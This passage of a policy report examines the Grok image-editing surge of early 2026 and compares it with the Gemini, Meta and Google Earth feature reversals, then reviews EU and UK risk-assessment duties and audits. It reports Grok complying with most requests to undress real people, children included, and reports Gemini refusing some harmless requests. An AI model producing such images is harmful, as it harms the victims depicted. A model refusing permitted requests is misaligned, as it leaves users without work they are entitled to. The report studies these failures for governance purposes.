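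Conger and colleagues report that limiting image-making to subscribers significantly reduced the number of images on X, but they give no figure. Both large counts stop at 8 January, so they can't be used to measure the later block's additional effect. The Times found that Grok's X account had since largely ignored the requests named in the new rule, though it still fulfilled some similar ones.

A fall on X might also overstate the fall in total use, because outsiders could count Grok's public posts but not the images people made privately in the app. Siddiqui and colleagues cite figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that average daily downloads of the app worldwide were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December. Some of the new users may have come from X after it stopped free accounts from making images. A move from public replies to private use would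 still have spared victims some exposure.

Restricting image generation did not remove the images Grok had already made. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the center's sample were still reachable on 15 January, and that some images remained reachable after X had removed the posts. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), citing a Wired investigation, reported that dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an American politician were still on Grok's website in June. A developer that restricts image generation needs a separate plan for finding and deleting existing images.

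There is also no good evidence that xAI had found a lasting fix by October 2026. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported investigative findings, credited to Reuters, that Grok was still generating sexualised images of people without their consent. These findings may come from Ofcom's investigation of X, but the article doesn't make that clear. It directly attributes one finding to Ofcom, that some users who hadn't verified their age could still reach pornography on X, a problem X had since corrected. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert.

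### The warnings before the surge

Some staff knew about the failure before the surge multiplied it. One person who worked on Grok's image generator told the Post that requests to undress people had been common since spring 2025 and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June 2025, a post on X about such requests drew more than 27 million views.

Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, two people told the Post. X usually detected child abuse material by matching uploads against a database of known images, but a newly generated picture has no match there. Staff at X also had trouble working out which team at xAI to contact.

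xAI's own AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to two of the Post's sources, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. That team was responsible for major harms such as help with cyberweapons, so its size doesn't directly show how many people were checking image edits. A small group of senior leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, and three of them announced their departures in early December, just weeks before the button appeared.

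More staff might have written the triage rules and tested the button before launch. But the former employees also described managers who ignored warnings, loosened the rules on sexual material and promoted a measure of how many seconds people spent with Grok. A safety team of 50 would have had the same trouble if nobody who could delay a launch listened to it. These accounts come mostly from anonymous former employees, several of whom objected to the company's direction, though the Post also obtained documents.

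Musk, xAI and X didn't answer the Post's detailed questions, and xAI and X didn't respond to the Times. Musk said publicly that he knew of no "naked underage images" from Grok, that it would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that the company immediately fixed any bug that adversarial users exploited. The first statement doesn't contradict the center's count, which included children in swimwear and underwear. The explanation about adversarial users is harder to accept, because about two in three images in the center's random sample were sexualised. Making such images was the most common use of the tool that week, and there was no sign that it took special skill.

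After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one for building models to detect abusive content.

### Three faster reversals

Google and Meta have each shut down an image function after public criticism, in one case within about a day.

| Feature | Launch | Surge or outcry | First restriction | Lasting fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's image editing on X | Button added in late December 2025 | From 31 December | 8 or 9 January 2026, subscribers only | None established by October 2026 |
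| Images of people in Gemini | Early February 2024 | Week of 19 February | 22 February, paused | Gradual return from 28 August |
| Meta's images from Instagram accounts | 7 July 2026 | 7 to 10 July | 10 July, withdrawn | The withdrawal itself |
| AI images in Google Earth | 30 July 2026 | 30 to 31 July | 31 July, removed | Stronger guardrails promised, with no date |

Google had adjusted its Gemini chatbot to show a range of people when users asked for, say, a football team. The adjustment also affected requests where a range made no sense, so Gemini misrepresented the race of historical figures. Separately, it had become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. The Google senior vice president responsible for the area gave both explanations in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), the day after Google paused the feature.

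Public anger prompted this pause. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that Musk was among those calling Google "woke", and Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* dates the viral images to the same week. Raghavan thanked users for their feedback and didn't mention heavy use. Google switched off only images of people. A narrower block would have been hard because the fault could affect any request involving people, and no list of forbidden subjects would have isolated it.

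On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator that let people mention a public Instagram account and use its content in a new picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that users could do this with any adult's public account and that Meta didn't notify the account holder. People who objected had to switch the function off in their settings, according to Fox Business' *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*.

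Meta withdrew an AI image feature a little over three days after announcing it. According to the timestamps in Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the company published the launch post at 11:05 a.m. Pacific time on 7 July and added the withdrawal notice at 3:45 p.m. on 10 July. Meta said it had heard the feedback and that the feature had "missed the mark". *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, by Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, reports that the criticism concerned privacy and came partly from a Hollywood union. Neither Meta's post nor the news reports of the withdrawal mention unusually high use.

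The rest of Muse Image stayed available, including its tools for editing and combining photographs. The withdrawal therefore removed an easy way to use a stranger's pictures, but people could still do so with the remaining tools. Meta also deleted the feature's original description from its launch post, so readers now have to rely on news reports to learn what the feature offered.

**Google Earth.** On 30 July 2026 Google let all web users worldwide generate pictures from Google Earth's satellite, aerial and 3D views, without a staged release. The launch post, *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (Horowitz, 2026), suggested uses such as showing pupils ancient Pompeii or showing clients a planned building.

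Google put visible and invisible watermarks on the images and didn't support downloading them or sharing them outside Google Earth, according to its *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*. But people could share screenshots, and by the next day Google had seen some that appeared to break its rules. It announced that it was removing the tool while it worked on stronger guardrails, according to NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* (Hong, 2026) calls this a discontinuation, but "pause" seems closer to Google's statement, which implied that the tool could return.

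Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) reports that journalists and investigators who use satellite images to check the news had warned about the tool. Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, told NPR that it had not refused any of the false scenes he tried, including some in war zones. NPR easily made pictures of two disasters that hadn't happened. Google said it blocked harmful topics, so outsiders had found a serious gap within a day. A trial with a few dozen such investigators would probably have revealed the gap before launch.

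Google replied that other people couldn't see the pictures in the main version of Google Earth. This answers the worry that false images might get into Google's map, but it doesn't help someone who sees a fake bomb crater on social media. The invisible watermark helps only people who think to check for it. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat also told NPR that governments would find it easier to dismiss real satellite images as fake, a harm that removing individual fakes can't undo.

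As with Gemini and Meta, the public statements point to misuse and criticism, not high use. All three cases show how quickly a company can switch off a feature under public pressure, but they offer little evidence of whether it would do so during a surge, when millions of people would lose it.

The companies' responses also didn't match the severity of the harm. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people for six months over pictures that were mainly inaccurate or offensive. X never announced a complete pause of Grok's image generation, although it was publicly producing images that undressed real people, including children. But X imposed its first restriction less than two weeks after launch, while Google took three weeks in 2024.

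### What a pause costs, and when a partial limit is enough

A pause takes the feature away from everyone, including people who were using it well. For six months, nobody could use Gemini to generate even harmless pictures of people, such as someone walking a dog. Google acknowledged that mapping professionals had found useful purposes for the Google Earth tool during the one day it was available. Some users will switch to a rival, perhaps one with weaker safeguards, and the developer stops learning from real use during the pause.

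In an update on its investigation into X, Ofcom (2026) explained that the law sets a high bar for orders to block a website because they could affect freedom of expression. The case against pausing a single feature is weaker, since people can keep posting and reading without it.

According to the Times's figures, Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women and 290,000 other images on an average day from 31 December to 8 January. As a rough estimate from the earlier formula, a pause would have been worthwhile if preventing one sexualised image justified losing about 1.4 other images. With the center's broader definition and higher share, the figure falls to about 0.5. It is hard to think of a reasonable view on which preventing a public image that undresses a stranger matters less than that, even allowing for some pictures that people had wanted of themselves.

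If X had paused Grok's image-making on 3 January, after the Grok account posted about lapses, it would have prevented about 1.2 million sexualised images of women and 1.7 million other images by the end of 8 January. This assumes that Grok posted images at a steady rate, which it probably didn't. xAI had shown it could act faster in July 2025, when it disabled Grok's replies on X within 16 hours of a faulty update.

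All four criteria supported a pause. The harm was severe and hard to reverse, many victims had never used Grok, and X took about five days after its first restriction to announce a narrower block. The strongest argument against a complete pause is that it would also have stopped people from generating landscapes and cartoons. X could have avoided this by pausing only edits to photographs of people.

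Restricting part of a feature works when software can reliably separate the harmful use from other uses. A ban on editing any photograph of a real person is easier to enforce than a ban on sexualising photographs of people without their consent, because a picture doesn't show whether the person consented. The broader ban would also stop people from retouching their own holiday photographs, so the developer should treat it as temporary and narrow it as its filters improve.

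The Google Earth tool is a harder case because people can present the same convincing picture of a hospital honestly, as a plan, or falsely, as a building that exists. A filter on the image can't detect the difference. Google could instead limit the tool to architects, teachers and planners whose identity it has checked, though a verified user can still leak a picture. It could also reopen the tool for infographics and obviously fanciful scenes, which are less likely to pass for news.

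The obvious way to limit Meta's Instagram function without withdrawing it was to make it opt-in. People who wanted friends to put them on birthday cards could have allowed it, and everyone else would have been excluded by default. OpenAI had used a similar design for faces in Sora nine months earlier. Meta could have kept part of the function and met the main objection, but fewer people could have appeared in pictures.

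If a developer limits a feature at only one access point, people may move to another. If 80% of the harm comes through public replies and a quarter of the people responsible switch to an app where they do as much harm as before, closing public replies prevents 60% of the total harm. Before relying on the limit, the developer should use its own records to estimate how many people will move. For Grok, only xAI and X could have counted how many people moved from the social network to the app.

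Commercial interests can distort these comparisons. In January Grok climbed into the top ten free apps on Apple's store, having previously ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT, and Musk celebrated the rankings. Later, before its stock market listing, SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, estimated the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic. A manager who has to decide within hours can see the downloads but not the lawsuits that come months later, which is a good reason to agree the conditions for a pause before launch.

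The developer should also decide what will end the pause. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before Gemini would generate images of people again, but didn't say what result would be good enough. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, the feature returned in August 2024, first for paying users in English, after Google had improved its test sets and carried out red teaming. Google ruled out photorealistic images of identifiable people and any depiction of minors. This was a cautious way to reopen, but Google didn't publish the test results, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the fix had needed all six months.

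## Legal duties to assess a feature before launch or major change

Most of the reviews described so far were voluntary, and developers could change them at any time. EU and UK law requires some companies to assess a feature's risks before launching it or making a major change to it.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large". Article 34 requires these services to assess their risks at least once a year, and also "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks.

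The risks include illegal content, harm to children, and damage to fundamental rights such as dignity and privacy. These rights belong to everyone, so a company has to consider people who have never used its service. It must weigh the severity and probability of each risk, send the Commission a report before launch, and take effective measures against the risks it finds, but it doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch.

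Article 34 sets no threshold for a "critical impact", so the company makes the first judgement, based on its own forecast of how people will use the feature. A company that expects a feature to stay small may decide in good faith that it needs no assessment. If use then grows fiftyfold, the growth doesn't count as a new deployment, and the next yearly assessment could be 11 months away. A usage threshold set before launch would close this gap.

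### TikTok Lite, 2024

In April 2024 TikTok launched a separate app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain. Adults could earn points by watching videos, liking posts or inviting friends, and exchange them for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok* (Lacourt, 2024) explains that the Commission feared the rewards would be addictive. It was especially worried about children because it suspected TikTok had no effective way to check ages.

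On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment for the app. TikTok didn't provide one, even after the Commission extended the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the rewards programme. TikTok suspended the programme two days later.

TikTok promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. On 5 August, 105 days after the case opened, the Commission made both promises legally binding and closed the case. It was the first case the Commission had closed under the Act, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024).

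The case probably moved quickly because the Commission was asking for a document that TikTok should already have had. The Commission could act on the missing report without first proving that the rewards were addictive. TikTok also had little to lose, since the programme was new, ran in only two countries and wasn't part of its main app. The Commission never ruled on whether the programme had harmed anyone, and neither account describes a surge in use.

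### The EU's case on Grok

The European Commission opened its case on Grok on 26 January 2026, more than two weeks after X first restricted the chatbot's image generation. It is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, including the risk of gender-based violence. It is also checking whether X sent it a separate risk report before deploying Grok's functions. The Commission had asked TikTok for the same kind of report in 2024.

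In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. Vergnolle also concluded from the legal and technical links between X and Grok that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a "related system", which Article 34 also covers, although X could argue that Grok is a separate service.

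Every annual report leaves out Grok, which would be odd if X had told the Commission that Grok could have a critical impact. X could still have sent a separate report on Grok.

A fuller annual report might not have helped much, judging by how X assessed the risks it did cover. Vergnolle writes that X treated protecting minors mostly as checking ages and controlling their access to the platform. That approach does not cover a child who has no account but whose photograph someone else edits. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item".

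The case was still undecided on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle's article appeared. By then it had lasted more than ten months, about three times as long as the whole TikTok Lite case. The facts of the case might explain the difference, since Grok had been part of X for some time and X had already restricted it when the case opened. Vergnolle also describes intense pressure from the US government to enforce the Act less. No public evidence shows how much either factor mattered.

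### ChatGPT's designation

OpenAI had no duty under Article 34 when it launched its image generator in March 2025, because the Commission hadn't yet designated ChatGPT. That October, OpenAI declared about 120 million monthly users in the EU, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, when the declared figure was 159.1 million.

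The extra duties apply four months after the Commission notifies the company. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as January 2027, while PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) puts it at the end of December. From then on OpenAI must

- assess and reduce ChatGPT's systemic risks, both regularly and before deploying functions likely to have a critical impact
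- undergo an independent audit every year
- publish a searchable record of its advertisements
- give approved researchers access to data.

It isn't clear whether a new image generator in ChatGPT would fall under these duties. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and designated it as a search engine because it can search the web, but making a picture needn't involve a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They see a case for treating the chat function as a related system, which would bring it into the risk assessment, but they also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging.

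The designation also shows how long the duty can take to apply to a fast-growing service. About 15 months will have passed between OpenAI's declaration and the start of the new duties. OpenAI's video app Sora opened and closed in less than seven months, so a new company's app could go viral and disappear before Article 34 applied to it. A platform that is already designated must comply from the first day of a new feature.

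### The UK's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act covers three kinds of service, regardless of how many users they have: those on which users share content with each other, search services, and those that publish pornography. Services for sharing content must assess the risk that people in the UK will encounter illegal material, and those likely to attract children must also do a separate children's assessment. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, says they must update these assessments before making any significant change.

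It can be hard to say which changes count as significant, as with the button X added in December 2025. The button made Grok's existing photo editing much easier to find, though X might call it a small change to the layout. A sensible test would be how much a change is likely to alter what people do, regardless of how little code it takes. Ofcom has not yet ruled on whether X should have updated its assessment.

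Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January 2026, a week after first contacting X, and began sending legally binding requests for information the following week. In February it announced that its researchers would test X and Grok using accounts and devices Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

Ofcom had found that, in specific circumstances, account holders who hadn't proved they were adults could still access some pornography on X. X fixed this immediately. On 14 October Ofcom dropped the part of the case about X's duties to protect children, without making a finding on it, to make faster progress on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the problem with age checks wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the case.

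The narrowed investigation still covers X's assessment of illegal content, so Ofcom can decide whether X should have reassessed that risk before changing Grok. As of Ofcom's October update, the case was open and the regulator hoped to publish more before the end of the year. If Ofcom provisionally finds a breach, X can reply before the final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

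When Grok posts a picture on X, other users can see it, so X's duties under the Act apply. The Act generally doesn't cover a picture made in the separate Grok app unless the chatbot searched the internet to make it, other users of the chatbot can see it, or it is pornographic. Even for pornography, the main duty is to prevent children from accessing it. Ofcom said in February that it therefore couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service.

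This gap weakens the duty most when a restriction drives people from a social network to an app. Other laws partly fill the gap. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime in the UK to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. The UK's data protection regulator is also investigating X and xAI over their use of personal data to develop and run Grok. But the criminal law punishes the user afterwards, and the investigation doesn't create a duty to assess a feature before launch.

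### The EU's ban on nudification tools

Nudification tools use AI to undress people in photographs. The EU banned them in July 2026 by amending its AI Act, and the ban began to apply on 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* (2026). The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, didn't include a ban. EU governments and the European Parliament each added one in March 2026, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The timing suggests that the Grok scandal had some influence.

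The ban covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a developer may not put such a system on the market if producing this material is its purpose. A general image generator also falls under the ban if both of these conditions hold:

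- users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes
- it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A developer would struggle to defend its safeguards without test results, even though the ban doesn't require a written risk assessment. According to the regulation's introductory text, adequate safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably make such images less likely, and testers may generate illegal material to check whether a system complies where national law gives them a defence. Without that defence, testing for this harm can be a crime.

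The duty to correct misuse suits a surge better than Article 34 does, because it depends on what users do after launch. If a generator passes its tests but a way around its filters spreads on the second day, the developer has to respond to reports of the misuse, even though it hasn't deployed anything new.

The ban leaves out partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity, so it wouldn't cover many of the pictures of adults in bikinis that Grok posted in January. Pictures of children fall under a separate definition. For AI built into a very large platform, regulators are to start with the platform's risk assessments under the Digital Services Act. If the platform's reports on those assessments leave out its chatbot, as Vergnolle says X's did, regulators will have little information to begin with.

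### Do other commitments cover ordinary features?

In the United States, six companies have accepted voluntary commitments that could lead to more outside scrutiny. The commitments are part of a White House accord that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against. None of the deadlines Reuters reported is tied to the launch of a particular feature.

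Developers' own frontier safety frameworks rarely cover an ordinary launch either. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses catastrophic harm, so it doesn't apply to a tool that humiliates one person at a time, however many people use the tool.

| Rule or commitment | Whom it binds | When it requires an assessment | Record | Ordinary features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Services the Commission has designated as very large | Yearly, and before functions likely to have a critical impact | Risk report to the Commission | Covered if the impact is critical |
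| Online Safety Act | Services for sharing content, of any size | Before a significant change | Updated risk assessment | Covered, except most private chatbot images |
| EU nudification ban | Developers and users of AI systems | No set time | None named, but developers need proof that safeguards work | Covered for two kinds of content |
| US commitments of 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | No duty for each launch reported | Standards due in January 2027 | Unclear |
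| Frontier safety frameworks | Companies that adopt them | When a model may have severe capabilities | Set by each company | Rarely covered |

### Can a legal duty keep up with a surge?

Most of the harm in a surge can happen before a regulator opens a case. X first restricted Grok about nine days after the surge began. Ofcom had contacted X by then, which may have contributed to the decision, but both formal investigations began later.

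Cases over poor assessments have taken far longer than the TikTok Lite case. The European Commission fined the shopping platform Temu for failing to assess the risks posed by illegal products. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission accused Meta of not properly assessing scam advertisements, a risk that had stayed largely unchanged through four annual reports.

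| Case | Opened | Latest known step | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite, no risk report | 22 April 2024 | Binding promises, 5 August 2024 | 105 days |
| Temu, poor risk assessment | 31 October 2024 | Fine of €200 million, 28 May 2026 | 19 months |
| Meta, poor risk assessment | April 2024 | Preliminary finding, 3 December 2026 | More than 31 months |
| Grok on X, EU | 26 January 2026 | Undecided on 3 December 2026 | More than 10 months |
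| X, UK | 12 January 2026 | Narrowed, 14 October 2026 | 9 months |

PPC Land notes that the Digital Services Act sets no deadline for finishing a case. A regulator can find out within a day whether a report exists, but judging its quality takes much longer. A company that wants to avoid TikTok's experience could therefore submit a thin report and gain many months. To prevent that, regulators could require every report to contain a few things, such as test results and a forecast of use, and treat a report without them as missing.

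A slow legal case can still prevent harm if companies expect to be fined for skipping an assessment. Suppose an assessment would delay a feature by two weeks and cost the company €10 million in profit, and the fine for skipping it is €120 million. Considering only money, the company is better off skipping the assessment if it thinks the chance of a fine is below one in twelve. Fines under the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, so a large company could face much more than €120 million.

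Companies may doubt that they will ever have to pay. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, after a two-year investigation into matters such as its blue checkmarks. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is challenging the fine in court with the US Justice Department's support. By October 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines totalling more than £7 million under the Online Safety Act, but had collected only £135,000. Most were against small overseas services, and Ofcom expects large companies to be more likely to pay.

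The Commission can order interim measures before it finishes a case. When it threatened to do this to TikTok, the company complied without an order. Vergnolle mentions no such order against X.

Ofcom must ask a court for an interim order and show that a company is probably breaking the law and that the danger is too serious to wait. Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee in the letter *Online Safety Act* that an interim order takes about as much evidence as a full one. The breach must also be continuing, so a company can avoid an order by stopping for a while. A court can order internet providers to block a whole site, or payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from it, even if the problem is a single editing button.

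Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom apply for an interim order when it has grounds to suspect a breach and the matter is urgent. Griffiths also raised the possibility of a new power for Ofcom to order a company directly to take temporary action, which would be the most useful option in a surge. In the first week of January, Ofcom might have used that power to make X switch off Grok's edits to photographs of people, though only to protect people in the UK.

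A regulator acting on suspicion will sometimes stop a harmless feature. Parliament could limit the damage by restricting each order to one function and having it expire after, say, 14 days unless Ofcom produces more evidence.

### Does assessing first delay useful features?

The main objection to these duties is that they hold back many good features to catch a few bad ones. Users go without the good features while they wait, and a company may launch later in Europe or not launch there at all. Joanne Jang's argument about content rules also applies. If staff can't foresee how people will use a new tool, a long document written before launch may miss the real problem and give everyone false confidence.

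The delay needn't be long, because neither Act requires a company to wait for permission. Staff can write most of the assessment while they build and test the feature. Article 34 requires assessments to be proportionate to the risk, and requires them before launch only for functions likely to have a critical impact.

Launching a feature without enough review can also leave users waiting. Google switched off Gemini's ability to generate images of people for 188 days in 2024. If assessing a feature delays it by 10 days, users wait less overall as long as at least one assessment in 18 prevents a pause of that length. Nobody has measured how often assessments do this, and this calculation leaves out the harm that led to the pause.

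The objection is stronger for urgent fixes. A new filter or a changed system prompt could count as a significant change, and harm would continue while staff updated the assessment. As with content rules, regulators could reasonably let companies restrict a function first and update the assessment within a few days, while still requiring the update before companies loosen any restrictions.

### What an auditor should ask for

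An auditor who arrives after a surge should ask for these documents:

| Document | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every saved version of the risk assessment | Whether staff wrote it before launch or after the trouble began |
| Any decision that an assessment was unnecessary | Who made it, and what level of use they expected |
| A list of access points, with the company responsible for each | Whether a function was missing from everyone's assessment, as Grok may have been |
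| Test results for each type of harm, with the number of prompts and the version tested | Whether staff tested what users actually got |
| The surge scenario and usage thresholds | Whether the company passed a threshold, and what it did then |
| Approvals, objections and warnings from staff | What managers knew when they launched |
| The log of changes to prompts, filters, caps and content rules | When the first restriction and the lasting fix took effect |
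| Daily counts of uses, reports, unread reports and unchecked outputs | Whether the safeguards kept pace with use |
| Complaints from people who don't use the service | Whether the company heard from people in other users' pictures |

The auditor should take dates from the company's computer systems where possible, since staff can rewrite a report after a scandal to make it look as if they had expected the risk. A random sample of complaints and outputs is also better than one the company chose.

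A yearly audit may start many months after the surge, by which time the company has deleted some logs and some staff have left. The company should stop deleting logs as soon as use passes the planned threshold. If the logs contain illegal images, it will need legal advice on what it may keep.
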